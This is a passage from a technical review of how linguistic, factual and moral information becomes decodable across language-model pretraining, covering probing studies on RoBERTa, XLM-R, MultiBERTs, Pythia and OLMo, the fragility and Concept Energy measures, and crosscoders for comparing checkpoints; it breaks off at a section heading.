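Liu and colleagues covered more kinds of knowledge. They retrained RoBERTa-base, a masked model with 125 million parameters, for a million steps and saved about 62 checkpoints. One of their five test suites used fitted linear probes for properties such as parts of speech, named entities and grammatical links. On average, scores on these probes made 97 per cent of their improvement in the first 20 per cent of training. Scores on tests of facts and common sense rose more slowly and were less stable, and most took more than half of the run to reach 97 per cent of their best value. The model learned little on most reasoning tests. It stayed at chance when comparing the sizes of objects, and its best score on questions about whether something is always or never true came before training began.

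The order held across different training texts. Liu and colleagues repeated the run on Wikipedia, news and stories, and on corpora of 4, 12 and 36 gigabytes. Linguistic knowledge came first each time.

In *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021) asked whether a model must rediscover grammar to predict words well. They probed checkpoints of a RoBERTa model that made hundreds of passes over a small Wikipedia corpus. Probes for syntax reached their best scores after 30 to 60 passes. Probes for named entities and semantic roles kept improving, unlike ALBERT's, which peaked early.

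Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models*, retrained XLM-R, a masked model for 100 languages, and applied linear probes to the final layer at 39 checkpoints over 1.5 million steps. Probes that predicted which words are grammatically linked reached 98 per cent of their best score by step 20,000 in every language. Probes for inference, which predicted whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, took more than 100,000 steps to reach that level in most languages. In 12 of the 13 languages with data for every task, parts of speech and grammatical links were learned first, then the type of link, then inference.

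That regularity disappeared when Blevins and colleagues trained a probe on one language and tested it on another. On average, inference still came last, at step 274,000, but only about 21 per cent of language pairs followed the expected order. So the order describes how information within a language becomes readable, but is a much weaker guide to when two languages come to share a representation.

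Müller-Eberstein and colleagues examined early training most closely. They followed five MultiBERTs, which are BERT models trained from different random starting weights, for 2 million steps. The first public checkpoint, at step 20,000, already held close to the final amount of information for many tasks, so they retrained the models to cover the earlier steps and saved 29 extra checkpoints for each. They fitted probes for nine tasks on all 290 checkpoints.

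Probe scores rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000. In that period, the probes for parts of speech and document topic passed 90 per cent of their final F1. The probes for grammatical links and coreference also gained most of their score then, but kept improving slowly until about step 100,000. Named-entity scores continued to rise after that, and scores for sentiment and inference had a second, smaller rise.

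Besides F1, they measured codelength, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations:

L = −E[Σ log₂ p(y | x)] + KL(β ‖ γ)

The first term grows with the probe's errors and uncertainty. The second is the length of the probe's description, measured by how far the distribution β of its weights departs from a simple default γ. Two probes with the same accuracy can have different codelengths if one needs more complicated weights. By this measure, part-of-speech information kept getting easier to extract after F1 had levelled off.

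### Decoder models, 2025 and 2026

Most current language models are decoders, which predict the next token from only the text before it. An activation at one word therefore cannot reflect later words, although a grammatical label may depend on them. This may be one reason link length and depth are so hard to read from Pythia.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) probed checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B for lemmas (dictionary forms, such as "walk" for "walked") and inflection (such as past tense). In Pythia, inflection was easy to read throughout training. Lemma accuracy was higher at early checkpoints than in the finished models, while selectivity, the gap between lemma accuracy and accuracy on control labels, rose. Accuracy on the control labels must therefore have fallen even further, so word identity was becoming harder to read linearly. The paper interprets this as the models abstracting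 away from surface forms, but the linear probe results would also fit a change to a less linear code.

This also makes it harder to measure progress by raw accuracy, because accuracy can fall without the model getting worse at the property. In the smaller Pythia models that Wang and colleagues studied, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, control scores changed very little over training, and selectivity mostly followed the raw score. It is unclear whether model size or the choice of tasks explains the difference.

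The dates that probes give for when a property appears are less precise than they look. Wang and colleagues' results imply that the decodability of part of speech in Pythia 410M rose fastest near step 490, but before step 400 when they fitted the probes on half the labelled words. Their checkpoints are a factor of two apart, so this shift is less than half the distance between neighbouring checkpoints on a logarithmic scale, and a difference of that size between two properties is no evidence of which appeared first. Dates can vary more between layers. In Pythia 1B, the decodability of a token's overall frequency rose fastest between steps 32 and 64 in five layers, and between steps 512 and 1,000 in eight others.

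In small models, probes sometimes find no point in training at which a property appears. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) probed a fixed middle layer of Pythia models for bindings, which are pairings set up in the prompt. Accuracy rose above the guessing rate of one in six in the models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. In the models with 160 and 410 million parameters, it showed no reliable rise and ended at or below the guessing rate.

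Researchers cannot date early changes from a series of checkpoints that starts after those changes occur. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) related linguistic properties to the local shape of activation space. The main pattern was already in place at the earliest available checkpoint of Apertus, after 210 billion tokens, so only the Pythia checkpoints showed it forming.

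### Does syntax come before facts and reasoning?

| Study | Model | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | ALBERT, 1 million steps | Syntax and semantics rise together; syntax flat after 100,000 | Facts fluctuate |
| Liu and colleagues | RoBERTa, 1 million steps | Linguistic probes, by about 200,000 | Most facts and common sense after 500,000; reasoning mostly unlearned |
| Nikoulina and colleagues | RoBERTa, small corpus | Syntax, after 30–60 passes | Entities and semantic roles |
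| Blevins and colleagues | XLM-R, 1.5 million steps | Grammatical links, by 20,000 | Inference, mostly after 100,000 |
| Müller-Eberstein and colleagues | MultiBERTs, 2 million steps | Parts of speech and topic, by 10,000 | Entities, sentiment and inference still improving after 100,000 |

The studies agree that probes for simple grammatical properties approach their final scores early. They disagree about whether semantics comes later, and much of that disagreement comes from comparing different parts of the learning curve. In the MultiBERTs, scores on most tasks began to rise steeply in the same period and differed mainly in how long they kept improving. A researcher who compares the steep parts will conclude, as Chiang and colleagues did, that syntax and semantics develop together. A researcher who compares when scores reach 97 or 98 per cent of their best will conclude that syntax comes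 first, because it finishes improving earlier even though it starts at about the same time.

The choice of threshold probably also explains why estimates of when models learn syntax are so far apart. RoBERTa took about 200,000 steps to reach 97 per cent of its improvement, averaged over several linguistic tasks. With the same batch size, the MultiBERTs took about 10,000 steps to reach 90 per cent of their final score on parts of speech.

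The choice of layer is a likely cause of the disagreement over semantic roles. Chiang and colleagues read only layer 8, and a decline there could mean that the information moved to another layer. Blevins and colleagues found such a move in XLM-R, where the final layer got worse at many tasks late in training while lower layers often continued to improve. By the end, the best layer beat the final one by an average of 7.6 points at naming the type of grammatical link. Nobody has shown that this happened to semantic roles in ALBERT. ALBERT's shared weights are a less likely explanation for the disagreement, since Chiang and colleagues report that their findings generalise to BERT and ELECTRA, which don't share weights in this way.

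The evidence that models learn facts later than linguistic properties is weaker than the usual summary suggests. Liu and colleagues tested linguistic properties with fitted probes, but tested facts by having the model fill in a blank with the exact word. A model's own answers can lag far behind what a probe can read, as the experiment with nine sentences showed, so comparing the two exaggerates the delay. Their data allow a fairer comparison between two test suites that used no fitted probes. One tested whether the model scores grammatical sentences higher than ungrammatical ones, and the other did the same for sensible and senseless sentences. The model reached 97 per cent of its best score on the grammar suite 36 per cent of the way through training, but took more than half of training to do the same on most of the common-sense tests. The order is therefore the same in this comparison,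 but the gap is smaller.

The results also depend on which facts are tested. Chiang and colleagues found that ALBERT's scores stayed level for some kinds of fact but rose and fell for others, and they suggested that the model forgets what it has not seen recently. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference between these results and their own to the test questions, because RoBERTa's scores also levelled off quickly on the set that ALBERT's questions came from, but kept improving on two other sets. They also found that RoBERTa learned facts very slowly from stories, which probably contain few of the facts in the tests.

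The order may also arise because models learn common patterns before rare ones, regardless of linguistic category. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues broke their scores down by class and found that, even within part-of-speech tagging, scores for nouns kept improving after those for other classes had levelled off. Among named entities, scores for people and organisations improved late, but those for times and numbers did not. The classes that improved late are open-ended, and new members keep appearing in the training data. A part-of-speech score therefore partly reflects knowledge about the world.

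Probe results also depend on how much context a label requires. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) found that in OLMo 2 1B, probes for moral and emotional words levelled off near 0.97 accuracy, while probes for syntax and for meanings spread over several words levelled off near 0.77. Moral and emotional content, though semantic, was easier to detect than syntax here because a single word was enough to identify it.

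The type of model seems to matter less. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) tested Pythia 12B's behaviour and found that it learned the form of constructions such as "let alone" before their meaning. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found that features in early checkpoints of decoder models mostly respond to word parts and irregular plurals, while later ones respond more often to syntax and meaning. But neither study compares grammar with factual knowledge. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) comes closer to testing factual knowledge by probing whether statements in the prompt were true. It found a linear signal in Pythia 6.9B that built up gradually over many layers, but the final scores were modest and the study had no syntactic probe for comparison.

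The claim about reasoning has the least support. Masked models of this size mostly failed the tests, so these results can't show when a model learns to reason. Question-answering probes on the MultiBERTs stayed near the 50 per cent baseline. On inference, which had three possible answers, XLM-R's best scores ranged from 54 to 63 per cent depending on the language. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe may also be too simple for such tasks.

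### Information the model may not use yet

A probe refitted at every checkpoint shows only when information becomes decodable. Wang and colleagues compared when subject–verb agreement became decodable in Pythia 410M with when it appeared in the model's behaviour. They trained the probe to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural from the activation just before it. The probe's selectivity rose fastest around step 297 (0.6 billion tokens), before the model's own preference for grammatical sentences, which rose fastest around step 1,414 (3 billion tokens).

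The true gap may be smaller, because some of the early rise in the probe's accuracy could come from a shortcut that has little to do with agreement. The last word before the verb is enough to predict the verb's number with 84.7 per cent accuracy, and the probe reached 93 per cent only after about 1,000 steps.

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) reports a similar delay in OLMo 2 7B. Early in pretraining, the model's activations for questions about people in the prompt became organised by the order in which the prompt mentioned those people, before the model could use that order to find the answer. The test included editing the activations and checking the answers, which gives evidence that a probing curve does not.

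### The same score from a different subspace

To see whether the representation was still changing where the curve was flat, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues compared the probes themselves. A probe for a task with several classes has one weight vector per class, and together these vectors span a subspace of activation space. For probes A and B, they computed sets of perpendicular unit vectors, Q_A and Q_B, that span the two subspaces. The singular values σᵢ of the matrix Q_AᵀQ_B are the cosines of the angles between the subspaces:

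angleᵢ = arccos σᵢ

For example, let subspace A be the horizontal plane in three dimensions, and let B be the plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). The singular values are 1 and 0.6, which give angles of 0 and 53 degrees, so the planes share one direction and differ along the other. Rescaling a probe's weights doesn't change the angles, because they depend only on the subspace the probe reads from.

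Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, the subspaces turned by about 45 degrees from each checkpoint to the next. Near the end of training they still turned by 5 to 20 degrees, although F1 had barely changed for a long time. These figures depend on the spacing of the checkpoints and may also include shifts between layers, because each probe used a learned mixture of all layers. Chance differences between fits are probably a smaller concern, because Wang and colleagues found that part-of-speech probes fitted from different random starts on the same Pythia checkpoint reached almost the same subspace.

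Models that started from different random weights were more than 80 degrees apart at the same training step. Separate runs need not use the same coordinates, and the probes still found each kind of information at similar depths in all of them. Within a single run, however, the turning makes an old probe less accurate. In the earlier example with plural nouns, a 45-degree turn would reduce the old probe's accuracy to 92.1 per cent, while a refitted probe would stay at 97.7 per cent.

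## What probe accuracy misses once it levels off

A model can keep changing while its probe scores stay flat, as the MultiBERTs did when their subspaces kept turning. Accuracy misses many such changes because it cannot exceed 100 per cent. In the example with plural nouns, doubling the distance between the two classes raises a refitted probe's accuracy only from 97.7 to 99.997 per cent. On a test set of 100 sentences, that is about two more correct answers, and any further separation adds almost nothing.

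Other measurements have ceilings too, and results near a ceiling can look random rather than flat. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, swapped activations between matched prompts in Llama 3.1 8B and measured the effect on refusal. The effects looked random, positive for some prompts and negative for others. Before the swap, the model refused 83 to 100 per cent of the harmful prompts, so refusal had little room to rise. The same swap changed the model's moral judgements consistently, which suggests that the ceiling, not the method, caused the mixed results.

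Two measures from 2026 are meant to track what happens after a probe's accuracy levels off. Fragility is the amount of noise it takes to make a fitted probe fail. Concept Energy compares how sensitive the model's next-token loss is to the directions a probe reads with how sensitive it is to those a control probe reads.

### Fragility: how much noise a probe tolerates

Fragility comes from the study of moral and emotional words in OLMo 2 1B described in the previous section. At each layer of each checkpoint, the researcher fits a probe, leaves it unchanged and adds Gaussian noise to the test activations. The critical noise is the lowest noise level at which accuracy drops below 0.6:

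σ* = min {σ : accuracy on h + σε < 0.6}

Here ε is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. A low σ* means the probe is fragile. The study first used five noise levels (0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10) and later added 30 and 100. A probe whose accuracy never drops below 0.6 gets the highest noise level as its score.

In the plural-noun example, noise of size σ widens the spread of the scores from 1 to √(1 + σ²), so accuracy becomes Φ(2/√(1 + σ²)). Accuracy falls to 0.6 at a critical noise of σ = 7.8. If the class averages move from ±2 to ±4, the critical noise doubles to 15.8, although accuracy without noise barely changes. This is the study's reason for expecting fragility to keep showing change after accuracy levels off.

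The results cover 37 checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, one every thousand steps from 0 to 36,000. The probes separate sentences that differ in one morally loaded word, such as "betrayed" in place of "greeted".

| Step | Mean accuracy | Mean σ* | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.586 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.731 | 9.1 | 7.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 4,000 | 0.942 | 18.3 | 8.6 | 16.7 | 30.0 |
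| 10,000 | 0.946 | 18.4 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 44.0 |
| 20,000 | 0.948 | 10.6 | 2.6 | 7.7 | 22.0 |
| 36,000 | 0.953 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 10.0 |

Accuracy stays near 0.95 from step 4,000 onwards, but mean critical noise falls by about three quarters over the same period, and the early layers end up far more fragile than the late ones. Taken at face value, this means the representation of moral words became less robust.

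### Activation scale explains most of the change

Critical noise also depends on the size of the activations. Halving every activation in the plural-noun example leaves the overlap between the classes unchanged and accuracy at 97.7 per cent, but lowers the critical noise from 7.8 to 3.9. Reblitz-Richardson's general advice in the methods note is to try an instrument first on a case where the answer is known. Rescaling the activations is such a case for fragility, which should stay the same, but raw critical noise changes with the scale.

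In OLMo 2 1B, activations are about eight times as large in late layers as in early ones. Noise of size 1 is about as large as a typical late-layer entry but almost eight times as large as a typical early-layer entry. The study therefore repeated the measurement after dividing each layer's activations by their root mean square (RMS), the square root of the average squared entry.

After the correction, most of the pattern disappeared. Mean critical noise rose slightly, from 13.8 at step 4,000 to 15.0 at step 36,000, whereas the raw figure had fallen from 18.3 to 4.7. The ratio between late and early layers, which had reached 14.7 in raw units, stayed between 1.8 and 3.1. At 8 of the 37 checkpoints, the layers no longer ranked in order of depth. The corrected measure therefore largely matches accuracy, which also showed little change in this distinction after step 4,000.

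The study still recommends raw critical noise for comparisons within one layer, including between checkpoints, but this is hard to reconcile with its results. After step 10,000, raw critical noise fell in early, middle and late layers while the rescaled average stayed flat, which suggests that activations shrank within layers during that period. Raw values are safe for comparing probes on the same layer of the same checkpoint, but comparisons between checkpoints need rescaled values.

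Dividing by the RMS may not be enough either. Rubin and colleagues, who also scaled their alterations to the size of the activations, warn that this does not guarantee equal disruption at different checkpoints. A model may spread its activations evenly over many directions at one checkpoint and concentrate them in a few at another, so the same amount of noise disrupts the model more at one checkpoint than at the other.

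The wide spacing of the noise levels also makes the score coarse. In the plural-noun example, the initial classes, the same classes at half the scale and classes twice as far apart all score 10 with the original five levels, although their true critical noise ranges from 3.9 to 15.8. The two added levels raise the maximum score, but neighbouring levels are still about a factor of three apart.

All of these results come from OLMo models, which are unusually easy to normalise. Reblitz-Richardson found that the largest coordinate of the residual stream holds 1.4 per cent of the variance in OLMo 3, 32 per cent in Llama 3.1 and 59 per cent in Qwen 2.5. A coordinate with 59 per cent of the variance raises the RMS to about 1.6 times what the other coordinates alone would give, so noise scaled to that RMS is about 1.6 times too strong for them. If such a coordinate emerges partway through training,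 as outliers do in Pythia, the normalised measure could change even if the concept does not.

The study also measured fragility at five checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, using the capped levels. Raw mean critical noise rose from 5.29 at step 353,000 to 6.19 at step 1.4 million. This later rise is not directly comparable to the smaller model's early decline, because the smaller model's checkpoints cover only the start of its training.

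### Moral words and moral situations

A saturated probe may have learned something simpler than the property it was trained to detect. The fragility study tested this with four sets of sentence pairs. It set the onset threshold at 0.70 for accuracy averaged over all 16 layers. It also trained a classifier whose only input is which words a sentence contains.

| What differs within a pair | Onset (step) | Accuracy from words alone |
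|---|---|---|
| One morally loaded word | 1,000 | 0.86 |
| One emotional adjective | 2,000 | 0.80 |
| Mild words that change the morality of an act | 5,000 | 0.63 |
| Whether the syntax is well formed | 6,000 | 0.59 |

The third set contains compositional pairs. In one pair, a man gives his last loaf of bread to either a hungry stranger or a wealthy one. Neither adjective is strongly moral, so the moral difference depends on the whole situation.

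The order of the onsets exactly matches how well words alone separate each dataset, so it could reflect how difficult the datasets are rather than the order in which the model acquires concepts. The last two onsets are also too close to rank. Across four splits of the data, the compositional onset came twice at step 4,000 and twice at step 7,000, and the single onset step for syntax falls between those two.

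A better test is whether a probe generalises to new kinds of pair. The compositional set has four constructions, in which the moral difference comes from the motive, the target, the consequence or the roles of the people involved. In the fully trained model, a probe trained on three constructions and tested on the fourth had an average accuracy of 0.848, compared with 0.598 for the classifier that uses only words. Across the early checkpoints, the probe's average accuracy rose from 0.55 at step 0 to 0.67 at step 2,000 and 0.78 at step 5,000, then levelled off near 0.82 by about step 9,000.

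This is good evidence that the probe does more than memorise particular words, but weaker evidence that the model works out the morality of a situation. The word-only classifier treats "protect" and "safe" as unrelated, whereas a language model gives them similar vectors, so a probe could generalise to a new construction by detecting pleasant and unpleasant connotations. Averaged word vectors would be a stricter baseline. However, the best layers for these pairs settled in the middle of the network, at layers 8 to 10, which suggests that some processing of context is involved.

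Probe results also depend on the quality of the sentences in the dataset. An early version of the moral-word dataset made one category, liberty and oppression, look unstable during training. Removing "neutral" sentences that had some moral content eliminated the instability. In the corrected data, all six moral categories were stable by step 3,000. The small differences in timing between them mean little, because each category had only 16 test examples.

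### Three training texts, one accuracy

The strongest case for fragility comes from a fine-tuning experiment. Three copies of the model started from the checkpoint at step 1,000 and trained for 1,000 more steps with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. One trained on fables and fairy tales, another on template sentences such as "Stealing is wrong", and the third on Darwin. Afterward, the moral-word probe's accuracy was 0.74 or 0.75 on all three.

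The model trained on templates was the most fragile, with a mean critical noise of 5.63, compared with 7.38 for the model trained on stories and 6.94 for the one trained on Darwin. According to the study, this is because the model memorised the templates, on which its loss fell from 5.5 to 1.0, and was left with narrow patterns that noise easily disrupts.

Activation scale accounts for part of the difference here too, because the template model's activations were about 10 per cent smaller than those of the other two models. The study recalculated critical noise with a formula that needs no fixed noise levels. The template model's critical noise was 29 and 37 per cent lower than that of the other two in raw units, and 22 and 27 per cent lower after dividing by the RMS of the activations. After this division, the difference from the story model was 0.44, with a 95 per cent confidence interval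 from 0.01 to 0.91.

Fragility can probably distinguish between models that accuracy cannot, but the evidence is one run per text and an interval that barely excludes zero. The texts also differed in length, so the number of repetitions varied along with the kind of text. In 1,000 steps, training went through the stories about eight times, Darwin about five times and the templates about four.

### Concept Energy: where the loss is sensitive

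Fragility depends only on the activations and the probe. Concept Energy, introduced by Wang and colleagues, also depends on the model's training objective. It starts from the gradient g of the next-token loss with respect to an activation h. This vector points in the direction in which a small change to h would raise the loss fastest, and its length is the rate of that increase.

The first step is to collect gradients at N positions in ordinary text and average their outer products:

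G = (1/N) Σ g gᵀ

This matrix, G, is the average gradient outer product. For any direction u of length 1, uᵀGu is the average squared gradient along u. The sum of its diagonal entries, tr(G), is the average squared length of the whole gradient.

The second step is to find the subspace that the probe reads. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class leaves a probe's predictions unchanged, so for C classes only C − 1 directions matter. Let the columns of U be perpendicular unit vectors that span these k = C − 1 directions. A regression probe has k = 1. The share of the squared gradient that falls inside the subspace is

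π = tr(UᵀGU) / tr(G)

A larger subspace captures more of the gradient simply because of its size. In a space with d dimensions, a random subspace with k dimensions captures k/d on average. The third step therefore compares the observed share with that baseline on a logarithmic scale, giving a quantity that Wang and colleagues call Optimization Engagement:

OE = log₂(π / (k/d))

The last step repeats the calculation for a control probe, fitted on random labels tied to word identity, and subtracts the result:

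Concept Energy = OE(real) − OE(control)

Suppose activations have three entries and the gradients at two positions are (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1). The average squared gradient is 4 along the first coordinate and 0.5 along each of the others, or 5 in total. Suppose also that the real probe reads the first coordinate and the control probe reads the second. The real probe's share is 0.8, so its OE is log₂(0.8 × 3) = 1.26. The control's share is 0.1, so its OE is −1.74. The Concept Energy is the difference, 3, so the real probe's direction captures 2³ = 8 times as much squared gradient as the control's. The random baseline cancels out when the two subspaces have the same number of dimensions.

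High Concept Energy shows that the loss is sensitive to a concept's direction in the activations. Wang and colleagues interpret it more strongly, as a sign that the loss is putting pressure on the concept. But the formula squares the gradients, so pushes in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling, and energy can be high with no net push either way. The gradient is also taken with respect to the activations, not the weights, so it does not show how the next training step will change the representation. The loss may be sensitive to a direction because the model is still learning to use it, or because the model already depends on it.

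### Does the energy peak come before the probe's largest gain?

Wang and colleagues calculated Concept Energy for the 12 properties, or concepts, they probed at 19 checkpoints of Pythia 410M and 1B. Five concern how common or predictable a token is, four concern syntax, and three concern entities and word meaning. The gradients came from 1,000 passages of Wikipedia text, at up to eight positions in each.

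Over the first 32 steps, energy was close to zero, and only 59 per cent of the measurements in the 1B model were positive, compared with 90 per cent from step 64 onwards. Most values were small. In the 410M model from step 64, the median for part of speech was 0.38, which means the real probe's subspace captured about 30 per cent more of the squared gradient than the control's. For a word's depth in the grammatical tree, the difference was about 6 per cent. The median was highest for overall token frequency, where the real probe's subspace captured about twice the control's share.

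They dated each concept's first clear energy peak and its steepest rise in selectivity (the probe's score minus the control probe's). They averaged the dates over layers, giving more weight to layers with more energy, and treated dates within a factor of √2 of each other as the same. The first peak came before the steepest rise for 11 of the 12 concepts in the 410M model and for 9 of the 12 in the 1B model.

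The result depends heavily on how the energy event is defined. The table shows how many concepts, and how many individual layers, had the energy event before, at the same time as, or after the probe's steepest rise.

| Energy event | Concepts, 410M | Concepts, 1B | Layers, 410M | Layers, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 | 201 / 59 / 28 | 130 / 19 / 40 |
| Highest value | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 | 129 / 78 / 81 | 87 / 25 / 77 |
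| Half of all positive energy | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 | 93 / 56 / 139 | 53 / 44 / 92 |

Under the last definition, energy comes after the probe's gain in more layers than it comes before. Wang and colleagues chose the first peak because their hypothesis is about when the loss first becomes sensitive to a concept. The choice is reasonable, but it favours early dates when a curve has several peaks, as about 45 per cent of the layer curves do.

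Noise makes this worse because a peak qualifies by its height relative to the range of its own curve, so a weak, noisy curve can produce a qualifying peak as easily as a strong one. Verb meaning in the 410M model has one of the longest leads. Its energy peaks at a step number almost 60 times smaller than that of the probe's steepest rise. Yet its median energy was 0.10 from step 64 onwards, barely above the 0.07 of the first 32 steps, and random variation in a single control probe with the same number of directions is about 0.08. Wang and colleagues ran no formal hypothesis tests, so it is unclear how many of the early peaks would appear by chance.

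The concepts with the cleanest curves give the least support to the claim that the energy peak comes first. Part of speech has exactly one peak in every layer of both models. Its energy peak coincided with the probe's steepest rise in the 410M model and came slightly after it in the 1B model. Grammatical relations have the next cleanest curves, and their energy peaked shortly before the steepest rise in the 410M model but not in the 1B model.

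### How much the robustness checks cover

Wang and colleagues use the same probe to determine when a concept becomes decodable and to define its subspace, which could create a false link between the two. To test for this, they fitted separate part-of-speech probes on two halves of the data and took one date from each half. The dates coincided, but part of speech had no lead with the full data either, so the check does not show whether the leads found for other concepts depend on reusing the probe.

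Another check reduced the part-of-speech subspace from 15 directions to fewer. With four or more directions, the energy curves kept nearly the same shape. With only one, 42 per cent of the curves peaked at the same checkpoint as before, although most of the others moved by only one checkpoint. The five token-statistics concepts each have only one direction, so their dates may be similarly imprecise.

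Results with less probe training data support using a control probe. With as little as one sixty-fourth of the labelled words, the peak Concept Energy for part of speech stayed within 14 per cent of its original value in the typical layer. Without subtracting the control, the peak was 1.7 to 3.1 times as high as with the full data. Using the probe's raw score instead of selectivity to determine when a concept became decodable made little difference. Under the raw score, energy came first for 10 of the 12 concepts in each model.

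Centring the data also matters. Log-frequency averages −6.93 in the training data, but a probe's constant term can move by only about 1.5 in the fixed number of fitting steps. Without centring, the probe makes up the difference with the average activation, a direction unrelated to the concept, which raises the control's engagement. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract the mean from both the activations and the targets. The timing counts for the 410M model were the same when they centred only the targets.

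### When has a model learned a concept?

Different measures can date the same feature to very different points in training, as token frequency in Pythia 1B shows. In most layers, the probe for token frequency improved fastest before step 1,000. The model's predictions were closest to plain token frequencies at step 128, then moved away as the model began to use more context. Yet at the end of training, the probe still explained 89 per cent of the variance in log-frequency. In the median layer, energy peaked at a step number about 180 times that of the probe's fastest improvement.

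The loss therefore remained sensitive to frequency long after the probe's accuracy had levelled off, and after the model had stopped predicting by frequency alone. For part of speech, the energy peaked once and then declined, though it stayed positive. Accuracy alone would not have distinguished the two cases, because it levelled off in both. For moral words in OLMo 2 1B, rescaled critical noise also stayed nearly flat after the probe's accuracy levelled off, so there is little evidence of continuing change that accuracy missed.

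A plateau also doesn't show which part of a concept the model has learned. The log-probability of a token given the one before it is the sum of two terms:

log p(xₜ | xₜ₋₁) = log p(xₜ) + PMI(xₜ; xₜ₋₁)

A token's log-probability given the two tokens before it combines the token's overall frequency, what the previous token adds (the pointwise mutual information), and what the earlier token adds. In the final Pythia 1B model, the best probe for this log-probability explained 76 per cent of the variance, but the figure for the earlier token's contribution was only 18 per cent. A researcher who saw only the first score could easily overestimate how much information about the longer context the probe was recovering, much as a high score on moral words could be mistaken for an understanding of moral situations.

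Neither fragility nor Concept Energy shows whether the model uses the information the probe detects, a limit Wang and colleagues acknowledge. In their agreement test on Pythia 410M, energy peaked at step 357, close to when probe accuracy was rising fastest. The model's preference for grammatical sentences rose fastest more than 1,000 steps later. That gap would be hard to explain if energy directly measured use.

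In a small causal experiment on OLMo 3 7B, the fragility study intervened on activations at each layer and measured the effect on the model's output for moral sentences. The average effect grew from 0.01 in the untrained model to 7.84 at step 705,000 and 7.95 at step 1.4 million. At step 1.4 million, the effect was largest at layer 0, while the moral-word probe did best at layer 10. The study suggests that the model stores moral information in its middle layers and uses it in early ones. But an intervention at layer 0 alters the input to every later layer, so a large effect there is weak evidence of where the model uses the information. Neither study ran the more direct test of removing the probe's own direction at several checkpoints.

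## One feature dictionary for several checkpoints

Fragility and Concept Energy start from a probe, so they can track only concepts that a researcher has labelled. Sparse autoencoders need no labels, but a researcher who trains a separate one on each checkpoint then has to match the features across checkpoints. A crosscoder avoids this matching by fitting one dictionary to several checkpoints at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic introduced crosscoders in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* to compare the layers of one model, and to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. At least three research groups have since applied them to checkpoints from pretraining.

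### How a crosscoder works

The researcher runs the same text through every chosen checkpoint and records the activation h(c) of one layer at each checkpoint c. The crosscoder has a separate encoder E(c) for each checkpoint, but it adds up the encoders' outputs to get a single list of feature activations f for each token:

f = ReLU(Σ_c E(c)h(c) + b)

ReLU replaces negative entries with zero, and b is a constant. Each checkpoint also has its own decoder, which rebuilds that checkpoint's activation from the common list:

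ĥ(c) = Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ(c) + b(c)

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i, and dᵢ(c) is the vector that stands for this feature at checkpoint c. Training minimises the average over tokens of

Σ_c ‖h(c) − ĥ(c)‖² + λ Σ_c Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ(c)‖

The first sum is the error in the rebuilt activations over the checkpoints. The second is the sparsity penalty, which multiplies each feature's activation by the norm (length) of its decoder vector at every checkpoint and adds up the results.

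For example, suppose activations have two entries, and the word "keys" produces (2, 0) at an early checkpoint and (0, 2) at a late one. A single plural-noun feature with activation 2 reconstructs both exactly if its decoder vector is (1, 0) at the early checkpoint and (0, 1) at the late one. The direction has turned by 90 degrees, so a probe trained on the early checkpoint would perform at chance on the late one, but the feature keeps the same index in the dictionary. It counts as the same feature because it is active on the same tokens at both checkpoints.

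The penalty for this feature is 2 × (1 + 1) × λ = 4λ. If the penalty ignored the decoder norms, training could lower it by halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector, without making the dictionary sparser. With the norms included, the same change leaves the penalty at 1 × (2 + 2) × λ = 4λ.

### Reading a feature's history from its decoder norms

If a feature does not help to rebuild the activations at some checkpoint, the penalty pushes its decoder norm there towards zero. The norms can therefore serve as a record of when the feature was present. For two checkpoints, the relative decoder norm is

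r = ‖dᵢ(c₂)‖ / (‖dᵢ(c₁)‖ + ‖dᵢ(c₂)‖)

A value near 0 marks a feature of the first checkpoint, a value near 1 a feature of the second, and a value near 0.5 a shared feature. With more checkpoints, each norm can be divided by their sum in the same way, as in these made-up cases:

| Norms: early, middle, final | Share of the total | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.90, 0.10, 0.00 | Early feature that disappears |
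| 0.0, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.00, 0.20, 0.80 | Late feature |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | Temporary feature |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | Shared feature |

A researcher has to compare the decoder vectors to tell whether a shared feature still points in the same direction, because the shares do not measure direction.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it came from. The features fell into three clear groups by relative norm: those specific to the base model, those specific to the fine-tuned model, and those shared by both. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 features of its own. Most shared features pointed in nearly the same direction in both models, but for a few thousand, the two directions were weakly or even negatively correlated.

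Most of the features exclusive to one model had no obvious meaning. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in a follow-up note, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, that exclusive features tend to activate on many tokens and respond to several unrelated patterns. This is a problem for research on training, because the exclusive features should show what changed.

### How the penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive

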